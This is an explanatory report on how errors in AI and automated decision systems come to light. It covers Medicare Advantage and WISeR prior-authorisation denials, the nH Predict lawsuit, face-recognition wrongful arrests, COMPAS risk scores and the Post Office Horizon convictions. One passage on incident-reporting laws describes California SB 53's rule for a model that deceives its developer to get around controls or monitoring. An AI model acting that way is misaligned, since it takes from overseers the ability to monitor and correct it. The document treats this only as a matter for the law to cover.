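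*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

| Outcome in 2024 | Denials | Share of all denials |
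|---|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | about 3,630,000 | 88.5% |
| The insurer upheld the denial on appeal | about 91,000 | 2.2% |
| The insurer at least partly reversed it | about 380,000 | 9.3% |

Only about 9% of all denials are known to have been reversed, so the reversal rate of about 80% among appealed denials does not show that 80% of all denials were wrong. If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the published figures are consistent with an overall share of wrong denials anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. The overall share would be 14% if 5% of the unappealed denials were wrong, and 36% if 30% were.

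Even the lower limit is uncertain. KFF notes that a reversal may mean the first request lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In that case, the insurer was right to refuse on the evidence it had, even though the patient needed the treatment. The upper limit could also be higher, because insurers decide the first round of appeals themselves and may uphold some wrong denials.

An independent check of randomly chosen cases can narrow the range. The inspector general of the US health department (2022) had experts re-examine 250 prior-authorisation requests that 15 large insurers had denied in one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13% of such denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed a little over 6% of all denials. Appeals therefore probably exposed no more than about half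 of the wrong denials that year, and the unappealed denials must have been wrong much less often than the appealed ones. These results may not hold for 2024, because insurers' rules and software have changed.

None of these figures separate denials that involved AI from the rest. The insurers report totals for each Medicare contract and don't break them down by type of treatment or by the tools their reviewers used. If AI-assisted reviewers made twice as many mistakes as other reviewers, the published appeals data would not show it.

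Since March 2026, insurers in several programmes have also had to publish some figures on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026) collected the largest insurers' figures for 2025. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (the programme for people with low incomes) and the Affordable Care Act marketplace, where people buy their own insurance.

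| Type of insurance | Non-urgent requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid plans run by private insurers | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The fall in the share of successful Medicare Advantage appeals from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that denials improved, because the new figure covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. Insurers also only have to publish percentages, not the number of appeals, so nobody can work out what share of all denials they reversed. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

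A high overturn rate may be a sign of a good appeals process. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, unlike in the other two programmes. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that this encourages insurers to look more closely at the first appeal.

Making appeals easier can lower the overturn rate while correcting more mistakes. For example, an insurer might wrongly deny 300 of 1,000 requests. If appealing is difficult, perhaps only the 50 people with the clearest cases appeal, and 45 win. If appealing is easy, perhaps 400 people appeal and 240 win. The overturn rate drops from 90% to 60%, but the share of wrong denials that the insurer corrects rises from 15% to 80%.

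Real appeal rates differ just as widely. In 2024, patients appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS Health but only 1.6% at Kaiser, where about half of the appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed less than 1% of Kaiser's denials, either because most denials were justified or because patients seldom appealed the unjustified ones.

### What lawsuits add and hide

A successful appeal corrects one decision but often leaves the cause unexplained. A lawsuit can reveal more. In the US, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. Discovery may give an outsider test results and internal emails that a company would not normally send to a customer who complained.

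General Motors' faulty ignition switch is an example from outside AI. The switch could turn off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. After Brooke Melton died in a crash in 2010, her parents sued the company. An engineer working for them discovered that GM had redesigned the switch without changing its part number, and GM's documents showed that its engineers had known about the problem for years. GM settled the case on confidential terms in 2013 and began to recall the cars only in February 2014.

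Confidential settlements are common because both sides can gain from them. The company avoids publicity and further claims, and the family gets its money without the risk of a trial. Other victims are worse off, because the people who know most about the fault have promised not to discuss it. Judges can also order the parties to keep documents secret during a case, so the lawyers may learn about a fault long before the public does.

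### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, shows how slow this process can be. The company and its subsidiary naviHealth use a program called nH Predict for patients who need nursing care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth describes the program as a guide to the care a patient may need, but the plaintiffs say the company used it to deny coverage.

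UnitedHealth says it began using the nH Predict algorithm on 1 July 2019. The plaintiffs sued on 14 November 2023 (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). The news site STAT exposed the algorithm that same month, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Patients had known for years that the insurer was refusing to pay, but a patient with a single refusal had little chance of tracing it to a program or learning that others had the same complaint.

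In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on whether people or software made those decisions, and a court could settle that without determining how accurate the predictions were.

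UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of discovery to whether it had used the tool in place of doctors for the patients named in the lawsuit, and the court refused. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on:

- how nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- what UnitedHealth's AI Review Board said about it
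- how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended how much care to cover
- government investigations into its use of AI for these claims
- how much money it expected to save on such care by buying naviHealth

The company can withhold the tool's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines, because the magistrate judge was not persuaded they were relevant to a contract dispute. The documents it must produce may reveal whether managers pressed staff to follow the predictions. But without the data and code, an outside expert would struggle to test the tool.

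The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it, since a company that changes its tools may also change its rules and staff. UnitedHealth's health-services business, Optum, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says the lawsuit has no merit, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

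In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth over the AI tool nH Predict, the plaintiffs allege that patients win more than 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both numbers are right, UnitedHealth has reversed roughly one denial in 550, and the tool's error rate remains unknown. Posts on social media often misreport the 90% overturn rate as the tool's error rate.

The case is still far from a verdict. UnitedHealth missed a 30 March 2026 deadline to hand over documents, partly because some records went back nearly nine years, and the court gave it until 29 April (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). In August the parties were arguing over whether the company had waited too long to raise a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

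The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than eight years after UnitedHealth began using the tool.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

People noticed problems much faster when the government began its own experiment. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had rarely required approval in advance. In January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) introduced prior authorisation for 13 types of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

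The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, hired a technology company for each state to assess requests with the help of AI. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* notes that CMS says the companies should answer within 72 hours and that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay.

Patients noticed the delays almost at once, but it took longer to learn how widespread they were. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who learned at his clinic in February that he needed approval for his usual injection. He had to return about a month later and spent ten hours on the road in all.

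| Date in 2026 | What came to light | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | 459 cases in New Jersey await a decision letter, some for 23 days | CMS |
| 27 February | The Arizona company has sent no decision letters | CMS |
| 17 March | The Washington company's denials "raise questions" | CMS |
| April | Some patients in Washington wait four to eight weeks for approval | A senator, who publishes a report |
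| 30 May and 23 June | Patients and doctors describe delays and puzzling denials | Readers of news reports |
| 8 September | Two companies denied over 20,000 requests in three months | The public, from CMS records |
| 27 October | CMS had warned four of the six companies by March | The public, from CMS letters |

Hanson quotes the letters in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. CMS knew of the backlog within about five weeks of the launch and demanded explanations and corrections. The public had to wait nearly nine months longer to read CMS's first warning.

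Doctors probably account for much of this speed. A pain clinic sees dozens of delays where a patient sees one, and it loses income until Medicare pays. An Arizona doctor told Tahir that by May he still hadn't been paid for nine injections. Doctors also have professional associations that can collect their complaints and take them to the government or the press.

The digital-rights group EFF (2026) requested CMS's records about the pilot on 29 January, less than a month after it began, and sued for them in March. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) announced the first release of about 1,000 pages, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reported the release of more than 800 further pages. Nobody could have requested UnitedHealth's records this way, because the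 Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case were still fighting over documents more than two years after they sued.

The released records include a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. They also show that CMS pays each company a share of the money Medicare saves when the company denies a request, but nothing for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal. Poor scores for speed and accuracy reduce a company's pay by only 5 to 10%, according to EFF.

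This arrangement discourages wrong denials only if patients appeal. In 2022, the last year with comparable figures, people appealed 6.4% of denials under traditional Medicare's older approval rules. If the rate were the same for WISeR, a company that wrongly denied 1,000 requests would lose its payment for at most 64 of them.

It is unclear how many of WISeR's denials were wrong, or whether AI caused the errors. Virtix, the company handling Washington's requests, denied more than it approved in the first three months. That might reflect bad decisions, or doctors who didn't yet know which documents to send. CMS official Abe Sutton said the agency had expected approval rates to differ at first from Medicare Advantage's, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

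PYMNTS also traces some delays to a faulty website in Ohio and billing errors in Arizona. The Ohio company, Innovaccer, had told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. If it did, patients there were at first waiting because the computer system was unfinished, not because an AI had judged their treatment unnecessary.

Some of the denials that doctors described to Tahir look more like AI errors. A radiologist had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the denial cited numbness. Another denial was for the middle of the back, but the patient needed an injection in the neck. Either a language model or a hurried human reviewer could have made these mistakes, and the doctors couldn't tell which. The head of Humata, the company that covers Oklahoma, said he hadn't heard of any AI hallucinations.

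Patients know even less about how the companies reach their decisions. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes an 83-year-old man in Seattle who had assumed a person was turning him down and learned only after his third denial that AI had played a part.

CMS says the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". Sutton told Tahir the payment backlogs were being resolved. Asked about suspected AI errors, he said only that the agency appreciated the feedback and would use it "to help providers better understand WISeR processes".

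The companies mostly blamed the rushed start. Genzeon, in New Jersey, accepted "full responsibility" for its backlog, and Virtix acknowledged procedural problems, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). Hanson points out that CMS's letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed. In July 2026, the Senate voted not to take up a proposal to repeal the pilot, which was still running in November.

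### Laws that require companies to report incidents

Appeals and lawsuits depend on the person harmed to file them. Some newer laws require companies to report serious AI incidents to the authorities, even if no victim has complained.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
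| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |

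SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until they do, the duty in Article 73 has little practical effect.

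These laws make it harder for a company to keep a known failure to itself, and they let an authority combine reports from several companies. But every deadline in the table begins when someone learns of the incident, so a company that never notices a failure won't report it.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, identified injuries to Medicare patients from their medical files and found that hospital staff had reported about 14% of them internally. Hospital managers said that staff had not thought of most of the others as something to report. AI companies may report an even smaller share of harms, because hospital staff at least see the patient.

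The laws also exclude many of the failures that appeals and lawsuits handle. A wrong denial of a back injection isn't a catastrophe, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require anyone to report it. In the EU, a system like WISeR's would probably count as high-risk, but its provider would have to report a wrong denial only if it seriously harmed the patient's health or broke a law protecting fundamental rights. Someone would also have to connect the harm to the system. The EU AI Act requires the organisation using a system to tell the provider about serious incidents, but that organisation may know no more than the provider does.

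A duty to report problems can discourage a company from looking for them, just as a lender may avoid testing for discrimination it would then have to correct. The AI Act partly counters this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but a provider that monitored only recorded outcomes would still miss most wrong refusals.

SB 53's rule on deception is the reporting requirement that comes closest to covering misalignment. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The developer must report the deception within 15 days of discovering it, so deception that the developer hasn't discovered goes unreported.

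## How do errors surface in policing and criminal courts?

Criminal courts are much better at finding AI errors that the other side can look up, such as an invented citation in a court filing, than errors in a face-recognition match or a risk score. Defence lawyers are expected to look for errors in the prosecution's evidence, defendants have every reason to help, and US prosecutors must disclose information that would help to prove innocence. But the defence often doesn't know that officials used face recognition or a risk score, or can't find out how the system works.

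### What keeps errors out of court

The Pew Research Center (2023) found that only 2% of US federal defendants went to trial in the 2022 fiscal year, while about 90% pleaded guilty and 8% had their cases dismissed. Someone who pleads guilty usually gives up the chance to test the evidence.

Francisco Arteaga came close to testing a face-recognition match in court. New Jersey prosecutors charged him with a 2019 armed robbery after New York police ran the search that helped identify him. His lawyer asked for the software's error rate, the full list of possible matches and the qualifications of the person who chose him from that list. In June 2023 an appeals court ruled that he was entitled to such information, but the New York police declined to provide it. Prosecutors then reduced the charges. Arteaga, who had spent four years in jail awaiting trial, pleaded guilty to get back to his two children.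 He maintains his innocence, and the case ended without anyone finding out whether the match was right.

Arteaga knew about the software, but officers routinely failed to tell defendants about it, according to The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), which drew on police records from more than 1,000 investigations. Many officers wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, told its officers not to mention facial recognition searches in written reports.

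Miami's police ran 2,500 face recognition searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned that police had used the software, although police said some searches had other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social media. If police had arrested the wrong person in 10 of the 186 cases, at that rate fewer than one of the 10 would have known that software was involved. The others might have proved their innocence, but nobody would have traced the mistake to face recognition. After seeing the newspaper's findings, prosecutors promised better disclosure but would not commit to reviewing all 186 cases.

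Even when the defence knows about a program, its maker may refuse to reveal the code because it is a trade secret. New York City's crime laboratory began using its Forensic Statistical Tool in 2011 to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA, and kept the code private. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence in one case. The defence's expert found that the program sometimes discarded data without notifying users. The laboratory, which had by then used the tool in about 1,350 cases, stood by its results.

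Police and courts also tend to disbelieve the accused, since guilty people deny crimes too. Robert Dillon told Florida police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, where somebody had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. He lived five hours away, a search of licence-plate readers found no sign of his car nearby, and an employee had described the culprit as a regular customer. Police left all this out when they applied for a warrant, according to the lawsuit described in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group that represents him.

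### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Face-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. It can return convincing lookalikes even when the culprit isn't in the database. Police often put the lookalike's photograph in a lineup with people who resemble the culprit less, and a witness picks the lookalike. The witness is probably making the same mistake as the software, but the choice seems to confirm the match. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups.

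In June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people in the US whom police had wrongfully arrested because of a false facial recognition match. Alain Vizcay Osorio of Kentucky appears to be a sixteenth, since the ACLU's list of states where this had happened didn't include Kentucky. The number of known cases is probably higher still. The Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, says it has seen seven such arrests in New York City in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Yu and Wessler's list of names has only one from the city. If the ACLU had counted none of the other six, the total, including Osorio, would be 22.

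| Person | Arrest | What pointed to the error | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quran Reid | November 2022 | He had a mole that the culprit lacked | Six days in jail |
| Trevis Williams | April 2025 | He was eight inches taller than the culprit and had evidence that he was elsewhere | Two days in custody, but the prosecution continued for a time |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | 2024 | He showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented a fraudulent cheque | Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 |
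| Christopher Gatlin | August 2021 | A video showed police steering the only witness towards his photograph | Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, after he had spent 16 months in jail |

Most of the known cases involve an obvious mismatch between the suspect and the crime. Yu and Wessler note that Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms and that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Others lived hundreds of miles from the crime. An innocent man who looks like the culprit, lives nearby and was at home alone would have much more trouble clearing his name.

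Gatlin was close to that position. Police accused him of an assault eight months earlier on a railway platform near St. Louis. He thought he had been with his family that day but couldn't prove it. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered little, first pointed to another man's photograph, then picked Gatlin after a detective encouraged him to think again. A police body camera recorded this, but Gatlin's public defender didn't get the video until an officer mentioned it while testifying. A judge watched it in February 2024 and immediately threw out the identification.

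The public can take even longer to learn of a case. In June 2021, police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited, and she spent six months in jail. The bank's investigator had sent a picture of the culprit to an email list, and someone on the list had run it through face-recognition software. Two of the three Maryland police forces were told only that somebody had "recognized" her. Yu and Wessler published her story about five years after the arrest.

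The known cases are therefore a minimum. The Washington Post examined detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence that the match was right. One of the 15 was in Florence, Kentucky, where police had arrested four people this way. Osorio's lawsuit is against a Florence detective. By January 2025, one of the four had pleaded guilty and the other three cases were pending. The person who pleaded guilty may have been guilty, but if not, the plea would have kept the case off every list of wrongful arrests.

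Clearing someone's record can also make a mistake harder to find. Payne (2026) reports in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that the authorities wiped the record of Dillon's arrest after prosecutors dropped the charges, and that a judge ordered the same for another man whom Jacksonville police had wrongly arrested. Both men had good reason to want their records cleared, but doing so removes evidence that a researcher would need to count such cases.

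A list of wrongful arrests is also weak evidence of how often the software is wrong. The software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but no independent study has measured its accuracy with the blurred images and loosely chosen matches that police often use. Some wrongful arrests also happen when the software is right. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau for cashing a fraudulent cheque after the software correctly identified him in a bank's video, but the bank had sent them footage of the wrong customer.

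Finding an error has not always prevented the next one. Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and Woodruff in February 2023. In June 2024, more than four years after Williams's arrest, the city settled his lawsuit and agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant for someone identified by AI.

Legal pressure is growing elsewhere. On 6 November 2026 the judge in Osorio's case ruled that the US constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the lawsuit continues. Gatlin has added Amazon Web Services as a defendant in his lawsuit, about five years after his arrest. The company says its terms prohibit police from using its Rekognition software for criminal investigations, according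 to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026).

### The dispute over COMPAS

Courts also use software to predict who will commit another crime. A wrong prediction is much harder to expose than a wrong match because a defendant with an alibi can disprove a match, but cannot prove that they won't commit another crime.

COMPAS, one of the best-known tools of this kind, gives defendants risk scores from 1 to 10. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of White defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

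Northpointe, the developer, replied that a score meant about the same for both groups. Among people with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were arrested again. Both sides had the arithmetic right. This invented example has 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 600 | 300 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 360 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
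| Rated low risk | 400 | 700 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 80 (20%) | 140 (20%) |
| People who don't reoffend | 560 | 680 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 240 (43%) | 120 (18%) |
| People who reoffend | 440 | 320 |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 80 (18%) | 140 (44%) |

A high rating means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, as Northpointe would want. But people in group A who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to have had a high rating as those in group B, which was ProPublica's complaint. The difference arises because 44% of group A reoffends, compared with 32% of group B.

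Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that no adjustment of the score can avoid this. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, then:

share of non-reoffenders rated high = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × (1 − *m*)

Here *v* is the share of high-rated people who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low. For group A this gives 0.786 × 0.667 × 0.818, or 43%. If two groups have the same *v* but a different *p*, their two error rates can't both match unless the tool predicts perfectly. People therefore have to judge which kind of equality matters more in a given decision, and more data won't settle that.

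The figures also depend on how well arrests measure crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, their recorded reoffending rate will be too high, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will seem fairer than it is. Using cost to measure illness creates the same problem. The records also lack outcomes for people kept in jail by a court.

Florida's public-records law let ProPublica's reporters obtain both the scores and the criminal records they needed for their analysis. Because ProPublica published its data, the economist Matias Barenstein could show in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that it had mistakenly kept some reoffenders who should have been outside the study period. Correcting this cut the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36% but barely changed the unequal error rates.

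### What a defendant can challenge

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, kept its method secret.

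In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts about himself that had gone into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required sentencing reports to carry warnings, including that the method was secret and that some studies had raised concerns about minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

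Checking the facts behind a risk score can reveal an error, but a defendant can't show how much the error mattered without knowing how the score is calculated. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), law professor Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on his form but couldn't prove that it had changed his score, because the developer wouldn't reveal how much weight the answer carried.

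Judges can't tell from the warnings the Wisconsin court required whether a particular score is wrong. A judge who reads them and still gives the score some weight may not be able to say how much. The judge in Loomis's case later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

### What later studies of risk scores found

Later research suggests that COMPAS is moderately accurate, but no more accurate than much simpler methods. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave volunteers with no legal training short descriptions of defendants from ProPublica's data. The volunteers' pooled predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only a person's age and number of previous convictions was also right 67% of the time. Researchers can run this kind of test on any tool whose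 scores and outcomes are public, without access to its code.

Wisconsin kept using COMPAS after the *Loomis* ruling. Federal prisons use a different tool, PATTERN, to help decide which prisoners can earn earlier release, and a 2018 law requires the Justice Department to review it every year. The department's 2021 review reported that PATTERN overestimated some risks for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. No prisoner could have discovered this from a single score, and the review didn't depend on complaints.

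A tool's accuracy also doesn't determine what judges do with it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges began receiving risk scores for some nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but the scores didn't detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending. Racial disparities grew in the courts that seemed to rely on the scores most. The paper first appeared in 2019, so these effects took more than 15 years to measure.

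### The Post Office convictions

The way courts treated Horizon, the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, is a warning for AI evidence. Until 2000, English law required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. Parliament repealed that rule because it was burdensome, and courts went back to presuming that computers worked unless there was evidence otherwise. According to Raji and colleagues, scholars and policymakers debating AI often make a similar assumption that deployed systems work.

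Sub-postmasters needed evidence of faults in Horizon to rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, the supplier, held the records. The Post Office was also the alleged victim, the investigator and usually the prosecutor, so most cases reached court without review by an independent prosecutor.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village Post Office branch, saw a shortfall double while she followed instructions from the Post Office's helpline. The Post Office charged her with theft, then dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money. It also insisted that she not blame Horizon, its accounting software. As a result, she was convicted in 2008 without any examination of the software.

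| Date | What happened | Years since the first convictions |
|---|---|---|
| About 2000 | Courts begin convicting people on Horizon's figures | 0 |
| 2004 | An expert in a civil case finds Horizon defective, and the Post Office settles | 4 |
| May 2009 | *Computer Weekly* reports on seven sub-postmasters with similar complaints | 9 |
| July 2013 | A lawyer advises the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about | 13 |
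| 2015 | The Post Office's prosecutions end | 15 |
| December 2019 | The High Court finds that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls | 19 |
| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions, including Hamilton's | 21 |
| May 2024 | Parliament quashes hundreds more at once | 24 |

Many sub-postmasters had noticed the errors immediately, and some had correctly blamed the computer, but they had little contact with each other. Helpline staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem, and each court saw one person whose accounts didn't balance. The High Court could take a different view in 2019 because 555 people had sued together, which let them pay for experts and forced the Post Office to disclose records of known faults.

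In January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the rule, English courts could still presume that a computer was working. The presumption spares prosecutors the expense of proving that every machine works, and most computer records are accurate. But it is hardest to justify for the errors that matter most here, those that produce a plausible result and leave no visible sign of a fault.

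### How long a wrongful conviction lasts

The delay for individual sub-postmasters was not unusual for a wrongful conviction. Hamilton waited 13 years to be cleared. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, which records US cases since 1989, the 147 people exonerated in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years to wrongful imprisonment. Those released before they were exonerated waited longer than they were imprisoned. Most of these cases had nothing to do with AI, and the average excludes people whose wrongful convictions still stand.

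Face-recognition errors seem to come to light much faster, usually within days or a few years of the arrest. But prosecutors or courts dropped the known cases before anyone was convicted. False matches may seldom lead to convictions, or the wrongful convictions may not have surfaced yet. The earliest arrest on Yu and Wessler's list was in February 2019. If a wrongful conviction from that year takes 13.5 years to overturn, the exoneration will come in 2032.

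Some wrongful convictions get far more attention than others. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014), Samuel Gross and three co-authors estimated that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the US are innocent. They found that exoneration became much less likely once a court had reduced a death sentence to life in prison, because fewer lawyers and judges kept examining the case. People who are serving a few months or have finished their sentences get even less attention.

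An error that lengthens a guilty person's sentence is the least likely to surface. Suppose a faulty risk score leads judges to give 1,000 guilty people 30 months in prison when they would otherwise have given 24. Together they serve an extra 500 years. None of them has an alibi, most have pleaded guilty, and each sentence is within the range the law allows. A researcher who compared enough similar cases might find the average effect, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia, but could not show that the score had added six months to any one prisoner's sentence.

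## When do professionals catch the errors of their tools?

Defence lawyers often don't know that the police used an AI tool. But professionals who use one themselves see its output every day, and their training should help them recognise a bad answer. They are most likely to catch an error when they can quickly check the output against something else. Even when they catch an error, they often fix it without telling anyone.

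### How experts learn from experience

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite views of expert judgement. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had spent his career studying errors, including his own. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman was sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, but results from officer training showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

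Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the work offers reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal unit could sense that a baby had an infection before blood tests showed it, because there are early signs and the nurses had seen many sick babies. By contrast, experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

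Kahneman and Klein also found that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right, and that people can be skilled at one part of their job and not at another. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a setting "kind" if it gives people accurate feedback and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes his examples. A weather forecaster soon finds out whether it rained, but a doctor in an emergency room seldom learns what happened to patients after they left. Hogarth's most extreme case was an early 20th-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. To confirm it, he felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

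A doctor who is an expert at diagnosis can still be a beginner at judging an AI tool. The doctor can learn when the tool is wrong only if they soon find out which of its answers were wrong and the tool keeps making similar mistakes. An update can suddenly change the kinds of mistakes it makes. Language models also write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, which removes a cue that people rely on when they check a colleague's work.

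### Automation bias

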